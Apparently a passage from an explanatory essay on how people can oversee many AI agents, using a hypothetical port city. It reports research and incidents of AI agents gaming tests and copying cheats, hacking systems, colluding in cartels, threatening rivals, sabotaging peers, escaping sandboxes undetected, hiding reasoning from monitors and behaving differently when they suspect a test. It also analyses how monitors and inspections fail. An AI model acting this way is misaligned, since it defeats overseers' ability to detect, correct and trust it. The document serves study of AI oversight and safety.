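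Another tool, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, puts a model's internal activity into sentences. An autoencoder converts information into another form from which it can rebuild the original, and here that form is text. This partly avoids the problem of the two reporters, because the test of a description is whether it captures the model's activity, and no inspector has to say whether the grain store is full. But a description could pass this test and still mislead people. It might leave out a small but important detail, or use a word in a sense that a human reader wouldn't guess.

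Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools like these, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even partial understanding can be of modest use. A monitor that detects "hide this from the inspector" in the food agent's activity gives the council a reason to open the grain store and let people look. But if the monitor finds nothing, the council has learned much less, because nobody yet knows how much such a tool misses.

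### Which public questions suit these methods

All of these methods depend on something people can check definitively, such as a formal statement, a sum or a grain store that somebody can open. Many important decisions have nothing like that. In research funding, for example, it may take years to find out whether a proposal was worth the money, and even then people disagree.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI judgment on this kind of question in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored at about chance and the third scored below it, even though AI had solved famous problems in mathematics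 that year.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would match about 46 labels, give or take five, so the best score of about 55 isn't far above chance. Choosing the best of several models also exaggerates how good it is, as it did with the food system designs. The labels are also opinions, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them, though nothing in the scores suggests this happened. It is safer to assume that AI judgment doesn't automatically improve as AI gets better at problems with checkable answers. METR's staff likewise found models' ideas for new tests of AI useless.

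Debate is also limited here, because two AI systems could argue about a research proposal for hours without reaching a claim that a person can check directly. If the AI judge is no better than chance and the human experts often disagree, the debate may only reward the more persuasive side.

In the port city, questions could be sorted roughly like this:

| Question | Method that suits it | What people still have to do |
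|---|---|---|
| Can the payment software crash or pay someone twice? | Formal proof | Decide what the software must guarantee |
| Did an agent calculate the pension bill correctly? | Debate that narrows to one step | Check the step, and make sure the starting figures are true |
| Is a new bridge safe? | Debate backed by many separate pieces of evidence | Take some of the measurements themselves |
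| Is the food agent hiding something about the grain? | Reading its internal activity | Open the store when there is a warning, and sometimes when there isn't |
| Which research should the city pay for? | None that works reliably yet | Use their own judgment, and spread the money |
| How much river water may the farms take? | None, beyond checking the facts | Decide what they want |

People can move some questions up this table by insisting on work that they can check. The council could refuse any bridge design without a proof or a stable argument for its safety, even if the agents said that another design was cheaper and just as safe. It would sometimes turn down a better bridge. The same rule would be a greater disadvantage in a war or a race between companies, where a rival might accept the better design without asking for an explanation. For necessities the loss seems acceptable, since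 a city that already has enough bread can tolerate a routing plan that is 5% less efficient if a clerk can check it.

The table also shows that much of the remaining work depends on people's attention. Someone has to read the specifications, hear the debates and open the grain store, and the agents could raise far more questions in a day than the whole city could look into in a year. Random inspections with heavy penalties could make a small number of checks more effective. The city would have to let AI systems watch one another for whatever people could not cover.

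## Monitoring many AI agents that influence one another

In the port city, a chain of five AI agents supplies the bread. A shop's agent orders from a bakery's, the bakery's orders from a mill's, and so on up to the agent that buys grain from abroad. Each orders 10% more than it was asked for, in case something goes wrong. An inspector who tested any one of these agents would approve it, because a 10% margin is prudent. But the margins multiply, and the city ends up buying 61% more grain than it needs.

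Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that a group of agents can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. Testing each agent separately would never reveal these problems. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which would each accept correction can form a group that does not accept it. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did by itself.

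In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed what they called distributional AGI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They argued that this ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents, so safety work should cover the network as well as each system in it. They suggested letting agents trade inside a virtual economy with controlled links to the human one, which would help contain a crash. The port city could do this for road space by having delivery agents bid for it in tokens that nobody can exchange for money. This would be much harder for bread, because the food agents have to buy real grain.

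### How cheating spreads

In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently to get the test answers. Anderson reports that the agents left one another messages through a channel nobody had intended for that use, shared methods of attack and began to call themselves a "swarm". One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests. The company once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

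It is hard to tell how much these agents influenced each other. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

In another case, 100 Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematical proofs in Lean and were told not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a gap in the grading program that let it turn an unproven statement into a trivial one. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fake proofs. After solving 37 problems honestly, the group "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents resisted by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

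#### Vaid's experiments

Neither case shows what the same agents would have done without the bad example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Every agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

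Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's code from the previous round. A program marked each piece of code "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

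Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose records contained only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would both produce and see more cheats. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted records. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for most of the study. It raised the rate from 9% to 86% in an older model, gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. The bad example had a large effect, though for the main model it was smaller than the gap between 4% and 94% suggests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

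Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it also cheated. When a line said that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, and the record also showed them code that worked. If the port city's inspectors published every fraud they caught in a log that all agents could read, some agents might learn from it how to commit fraud.

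Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing an agent may remove most of the bad influence.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% by the same round.

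Warnings helped much less once the system had approved a cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the record. This may explain why the whistleblowers at Google DeepMind achieved so little, since their platform had already accepted the fake proofs. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach a team before then. The port city's food agents could have a way to hold a suspicious delivery record until someone checked it.

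#### How far the results reach

The figures of 44% and 2% alone do not measure contagion. Neighbours can both cheat because of circumstances they share, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test, although none of the agents they could see had cheated. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

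Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. About four fifths of the agents were sessions of gpt-5.6-luna, and an agent that worked for several rounds was counted once per round. The ranking of models is also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues found that another Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The experiments are strong evidence that an agent's honesty when working alone can be a poor guide to its honesty in a team. They don't show how often a first cheat would appear in a working food system, or how far it would spread there.

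### Collusion without an agreement

Agents can also harm people by cooperating with each other. Several teams have put pricing algorithms in simulated markets, with each algorithm set to maximize its own profit. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which learning algorithms traded a financial asset. The algorithms had no access to the asset's true value and could infer each other's trades only from price movements. Suppose one algorithm trades aggressively and loses money, partly by bad luck. It stops trading aggressively, so it never gets the evidence that doing so would usually be profitable. If the others stop for the same reason, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would in a competitive market. Hadfield and Koh also cite Abada and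 Lambin, who found that forcing pricing algorithms to experiment more brings prices closer to the competitive level.

Some evidence comes from real markets too. Pricing software spread through German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose afterwards. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only where all the stations appeared to have adopted the software.

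Such agents have no secret agreement for an inspector to find. But the port city could still tell that bread is too expensive without reading the agents' reasoning, by comparing the price with the cost of flour or seeing what happens when a new seller enters the market.

More capable agents sometimes collude openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed the behaviour on training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but people could correct the problem only because they saw the cartels.

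### Cascades, races and shared blame

In a cascade, each agent's response to a problem makes the problem worse for the next one. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale helped set off a sudden crash in US share prices, which mostly recovered within the hour. Regulators found that high-frequency trading programs had traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds but had bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the contracts around. Selling quickly in a falling market is a sensible way for a single program to limit its losses.

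Agents that share a model or work environment can also fail together without copying each other. Anderson worries that some feature of a widely used website or body of code could trigger bad behaviour in every agent that encounters it. An overseer who expected scattered failures could then face thousands at once. The agents wouldn't need a hidden long-term plan to fail this way, so evidence that they have none would offer little reassurance.

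Competition can push agents towards behaviour that no owner would choose in isolation. For example, suppose a mill and a bakery could share a gain of 100 from a deal, but each owner tells their agent to accept no less than 60. The demands add up to 120, so there is no deal and neither owner gains anything. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom because owners can adjust an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human negotiator's.

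In an Anthropic experiment, agents working on the same codebase had slightly different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. According to Anderson, they tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The agents' instructions gave them a reason to disagree but not to attack each other.

Finally, a harmful job can be spread across so many agents that none of them appears responsible. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and given them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring initially missed the campaign because the harm was visible only in the tasks taken together.

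Responsibility can also get lost among people and companies. If a family in the port city doesn't receive its food payment, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built an agent on it, the office that used the agent, or another agent that supplied an old address. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the many-hands problem and argues that the European Union's AI Act handles it badly because the Act assumes that each party has a clear role and that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

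### What overseers can see without understanding the agents

Researchers have proposed various tools that would let people follow what agents do without knowing how they think.

| Tool | What an overseer can see | What the overseer might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for each agent | Which purchases came from the same agent | One agent acting through others |
| Link to a responsible person | Who has to answer for a loss | Why it happened, since that person may not know either |
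| Log | What the agents did and in what order | Anything the log leaves out, or that nobody searches for |
| Reputation | How well an agent has done similar work before | How it will handle new work |
| Monitor of one agent | Unusual or forbidden actions | A harmful plan spread over many agents |
| Monitor of a group or market | Copying, matching prices, totals that don't add up | Which agent started it |

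The chain of bread orders shows why a city needs monitors at more than one level. A monitor watching a single agent sees only a sensible margin of 10%. A monitor that compares the grain bought with the bread sold can see that something is wrong without any information about the agents, so even a clerk could do the job.

Proposals differ on whether an agent's identity should lead back to a person. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents issue their own identities, own money and trade as "economic peers" of humans. Other people or agents could certify what an agent is good at, or attach a permanent record of misconduct to it. Reputations would be specific to types of work, so a good record in reviewing code wouldn't count towards writing stories. An agent could also offer its reputation as security for a loan, because defaulting would damage that reputation. Xu argues that people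 could not approve the actions of millions of agents by hand anyway.

Xu also points out that nobody can shame an agent or put it in prison, which is a good reason to make a person responsible for it. A damaged reputation is a weak penalty if an agent can start again with a new identity. To keep basic control, residents need to know whose agents are buying up the warehouses, and a court needs someone it can order to sell those warehouses. Naming someone will do little if one clerk is officially responsible for a million agents, so the person or company named should have enough at stake to watch them carefully.

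Logs have been especially useful so far. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the reasoning that models write down as they work. In one OpenAI case from the paper, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but ending the run took another two and a half hours. Rein expects agents to get better at hiding evidence, so developers should protect the systems that record agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system. In the port city, for example, the food agents shouldn't be able to edit the delivery log.

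Monitors also have to search the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of relevant records containing a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. No group of people could have read 9.2 million records in a few weeks, but using Claude meant relying on it to judge whether Claude had misbehaved.

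### Monitors with the same blind spot

Developers now rely heavily on AI to watch AI. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor might look for mistakes, unauthorised actions or a strategy nobody approved, and can then block an action automatically or pass it to a person. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn note that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. They want independent evaluators to test whether the monitors cover every place agents work, whether they would catch a rogue agent, and whether anyone has good reason to trust them.

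Several monitors can make up for one another's mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Suppose the port city has three monitors, and each misses 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of problems, or 10 out of 10,000.

Now suppose that all three come from the same model and share a blind spot that covers 5% of problems. Each still misses 10% overall, so any test of a single monitor gives the same result as before. To make the total come to 10%, each must miss about 5.3% of the problems outside the blind spot. The chance that all three miss a problem is

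0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%.

This is 50 times worse than the city expected. Even if it adds a hundred more monitors of the same kind, the rate will never fall below 5%. A much cruder check may help more if it doesn't share their weakness.

| Arrangement | Problems missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent monitors, each missing 10% | 10 |
| Three monitors, each missing 10%, with a shared 5% blind spot | About 501 |
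| Two of those monitors, plus an independent check that misses 30% | About 158 |

The independent check might be a person who visits the grain store, or a simple program that compares weights at the dock with weights at the mill. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably one from a different family. This should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may still overlap. The city would have to measure the overlap by giving all its monitors the same planted problems and counting how many they all missed.

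Even that could be too optimistic, because real problems may not resemble the planted ones. If developers train agents against a set of monitors, the bad behaviour that survives will tend to be what the monitors can't see. The share of problems in the blind spot might then be much higher than 5%. It is also unclear whether bad ideas that spread between agents could spread to the monitors that read their messages.

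### Models that are harder to monitor

Models are also getting harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

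One such property is models' need to write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the best earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

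In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. This version refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

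Developers report similar problems. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The company responded by monitoring all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines several stages of training and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The study uses imperfect proxies for monitorability, but its results point in the same direction as AISI's.

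A loss of readable reasoning matters less if people can still see what agents do. The port city could track a delivery agent's movements without being able to read the agent's reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, and its sandbox results suggest that simple, well-protected environments are easier to monitor. Interpretability tools may also recover some of the information that is no longer in written reasoning.

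### Agents that suspect a test

Monitors and agents both need testing, but a test is less informative if an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, and found them in 43% of the records from its behavioural audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

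An incident in July 2026 shows how a model can behave badly in tests and well elsewhere, the reverse of what people usually worry about. During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

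A monitor that accepted the model's explanation would have treated a real attack as an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it believes everyone involved is simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Tests alone may not settle this. The port city could get better evidence by inspecting ordinary work that agents have no reason to think is a test, such as last Tuesday's flour deliveries. If agents always behaved well because they thought any delivery might be a test, residents would have little to complain about, but they would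 be depending on the agents never becoming sure that nobody was watching.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to combine tests, monitoring and other safeguards into one judgment about risk. It concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The evidence includes tests of the models, automated reviews of records after the work is done, and tools that block some actions as they happen. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

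In October, METR published its own assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the changes it asked for did not alter their conclusions.

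METR agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough to prevent one. The port city couldn't rely on that, because its agents already run the food supply, the pension fund and the patrol drones. Its safety would depend much more on alignment, monitoring and the ability to stop agents that go wrong.

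## How far limited human attention can stretch

Suppose the port city has a million agents, and each takes 1,000 consequential actions a day, such as paying a supplier, moving flour or sending out a drone. That makes a billion actions a day. The city employs 10,000 inspectors, who each review 100 actions a day, spending just under five minutes on each. Together they review a million actions, or 0.1% of the total. To review everything at that pace, the city would need ten million inspectors.

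AI monitors can look at the rest, but they may share the agents' blind spots, and someone has to check the monitors too. So a lot depends on how much the city can learn from the 0.1% that humans review.

A random sample of that size measures common faults well. If one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, agents commit 100,000 violations a day, and about 100 of them appear in the sample. Inspectors who recognise half of the violations they see will find about 50, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles. But if an agent makes a single fraudulent transfer from the pension fund, the chance that an inspector both reviews and recognises it is only 1 in 2,000.

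### Random inspection and penalties

Many tram networks have no ticket barriers and rely instead on occasional inspectors and a fine many times higher than the fare. The port city could treat its agents the same way, and a short calculation shows how large the fines would have to be.

Let *p* be the chance that someone reviews an action, and *d* the chance that a reviewer recognises a violation. Breaking the rule brings a gain *G*. Anyone who gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. The chance of getting caught is *pd*, so the expected profit from breaking the rule is

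(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF*.

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

*F* > *G*(1 − *pd*)/*pd*.

| Chance of review (*p*) | Chance of recognising a violation (*d*) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 20,000 |
| 1% | 50% | about 200 |
| 10% | 90% | about 10 |

The first row describes the port city, where a firm whose agent could steal $500 worth of flour would have to face a loss of about $1 million.

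Human understanding raises *d*. An inspector who knows what a lorry of flour should weigh will recognise frauds that look normal to someone who only reads the delivery record. Doubling *d* has the same effect as hiring another 10,000 inspectors. If nobody can recognise a violation, *d* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

Penalties this large create two problems. First, a firm can't lose more than it has, so one with only $1 million to lose has little reason to resist a fraud worth $5,000, and dishonest owners could split their business into small firms with almost nothing to lose. Second, inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one honest action in 1,000, about 1,000 firms a day would face ruin, so the city would need a second, slower review before it punished anyone.

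The formula also applies only to those whom penalties can deter. The agent's owner pays any fine, and may want to stop the agent from cheating but not know how. Developers can build penalties into training, but an agent may learn to avoid only the violations that reviewers recognise. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of the agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected, although the cheater lost very little by being rejected. When penalties don't deter agents, inspections still help identify which ones to remove.

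### When checking costs more than doing

The city also has to decide how much to spend on inspectors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once machine work is cheap, people's capacity to check it becomes the main limit on growth. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1) and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

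cost to check = *w* × *t*/*S*

*K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, *w* for the wage, *t* for the time until it is known how the work turned out, and *S* for the checker's experience. Time matters because, for example, an expert who approves a pension investment is answerable for it until the pensions fall due. Firms automate a task when the first cost is below the wage. They can afford to check it when the second cost is below a budget *B*, the most that checking is worth to them.

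As *K* grows, automation gets cheaper for every task, but the cost of checking does not fall in the same way. For example, suppose that *w* and *B* are 1, *S* is 10, and the results of harder tasks also take longer to become clear, with *t* = 20*i*.

| Stage | Tasks agents do | Tasks people can afford to check | Agents' tasks nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0.3 | 30% | 50% | none |
| *K* = 0.6 | 60% | 50% | 10% |
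| *K* = 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| *K* = 1, with half the experience | 100% | 25% | 75% |

The situation in the last row could arise because people gain experience by doing routine work, which agents take over first. In the model, people's experience eventually levels off at the time they spend on work and practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work fell from 40% of their time to 10% and nothing replaced it, their experience would eventually fall to a quarter of its earlier level, and checking would take four times as long. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections can become training data.

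Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that needs upkeep as well. It settles at

*τ* = *h*/(*h* + *ηg*),

where *h* is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking, *g* is the gap between the share of tasks that agents can do and the share that people can check, and *η* measures how quickly unchecked agents drift. With *η* at 1 and *h* at 0.2, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers alignment from 50% to 25%.

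Finally, they calculate how much harmful work gets through:

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work agents do and *s* is the share of it that people can afford to check. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check half, and alignment is 90%, then *X* is 50 units. This work uses real resources and passes every automatic test, but it doesn't do what anyone wanted. An investment agent might earn steady returns for years by taking a small risk of losing everything. If *X* keeps growing, the result is what Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output soars while less and less of it is of use to people.

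Their remedies mostly work by letting people check more tasks. Making firms liable for the harm their agents do raises *B*, because checking then saves them money. Simulated practice raises *S*, just as it prepares pilots for engine failures they may never face. Better records and instruments shorten *t*. A government could also cap *X* and let firms add agents only as checking or alignment improved.

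#### How much depends on the assumptions

The gap widens largely because, in the model, *K* grows without limit while *w* and *B* stay fixed. But a country whose agents made it far richer could spend more on checking, and people who had lost their jobs could train as inspectors. In the example above, doubling *B* would let people check every task. The second remedy is also doubtful, because Catalini and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience, in which case more experience would make checking more expensive.

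Two other assumptions make the model's outlook more pessimistic than necessary. The first is that unchecked work adds nothing to useful output, even if the agents are perfectly aligned. But a good routing agent still gets bread delivered when nobody has time to check its work. The second is that using AI to check AI carries a large penalty. Shared blind spots make this a reasonable worry, but the size of the penalty must vary widely, and it is close to zero when a small program checks a formal proof.

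Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities from data, and they leave the full mathematics of several extensions for later. They do establish the more limited claim that unchecked work piles up if spending on checks doesn't keep pace with the agents. Spending could easily fall behind, because a firm that skips a check keeps the savings and shares the losses with everyone else.

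### People who watch machines

Both calculations assume that human checks are consistently reliable, but people get worse at checking when they rarely find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the port city, where one action in 10,000 is a violation, an inspector who reviews 100 actions a day would come across a violation about once every 100 working days.

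*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready when it fails. An agent that keeps asking for permission also causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

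Medicine has some of the best figures. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software gave them reminders about their patients, and found that each extra reminder in a visit made the clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. Doctors found growths that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop, but a drop of that size within months is worrying.

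Some of the other evidence is less relevant to the port city's problem, such as the measurements Mitchell and colleagues cite of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Most of these studies also concern people who use AI for their own work, and a full-time inspector who doesn't benefit from an approval may stay more alert. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts and a person has to authorise each step as it happens.

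Careless approval can also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide its failures there.

#### Keeping inspectors alert

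Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from several fields. Overseers can write down their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor them. They can review related actions as a batch and leave routine checks to software. Employers can schedule breaks, move people between tasks, stop rewarding them for how many actions they approve, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the port city, a food inspector might spend one week in ten planning deliveries by hand.

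The most useful remedy for the city may be to plant known errors, as airports do when they show screeners pictures of bags with weapons in them. One planted fault a day for each inspector would make up only 1% of their reviews and give them something to find every day. The city could also use the planted faults to measure *d*. If inspectors spotted 3,000 of 10,000 planted faults, *d* would be about 30%, and penalties would have to be about 3,300 times the gain instead of 2,000. The true *d* would probably be lower than the measured one, as when the city tests its monitors this way.

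People may not like these methods. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Timing inspectors' reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and inspectors who know about it can leave a page open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They don't test their remedies together on people overseeing agents, so nobody knows how much of the lost attention the remedies would recover.

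### Sending attention where it matters

The port city can use complaints to choose some of the actions it inspects, rather than picking them all at random. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for a legislature to watch officials: police patrols, which look for trouble, and fire alarms, which let other people report it. Complaints are the city's fire alarms. If an agent drops 300 families from the payments register, the families will notice before any inspector does, and they don't need to know anything about the software.

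Complaints work only when someone feels the harm and can tell where it came from. If a bakery's agent overcharged a million households by one cent a day, it would take $10,000 a day and perhaps nobody would complain. An empty grain reserve harms nobody until there is a famine. AI could also flood the complaints office with millions of plausible letters, so the city might have to require each letter to name the resident making the complaint.

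For harms that nobody reports, monitors can escalate suspicious cases to people. Suppose 1,000 of the day's billion actions are serious violations, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Inspectors would get about a million alarms, which is all they can handle, and 900 would be real. A random sample of a million actions would contain about one serious violation, so escalation is far more efficient. But inspectors would still get more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and would soon expect the next to be false too. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the other actions, each inspector would get about one alarm a day and have the whole day to investigate it.

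The city should still keep some inspections random, because agents can learn what the monitor flags. If it used a fifth of its inspectors for this, the chance of a random review would drop to 0.02%, and the penalty needed to deter a violation the monitor can't see would rise to about 10,000 times the gain.

### Inspectors who stay inside the company

A few experts can also work inside the company that makes the agents, as resident examiners already do at banks, and look at its methods as well as a sample of its results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, so a test just before release could not have caught them.

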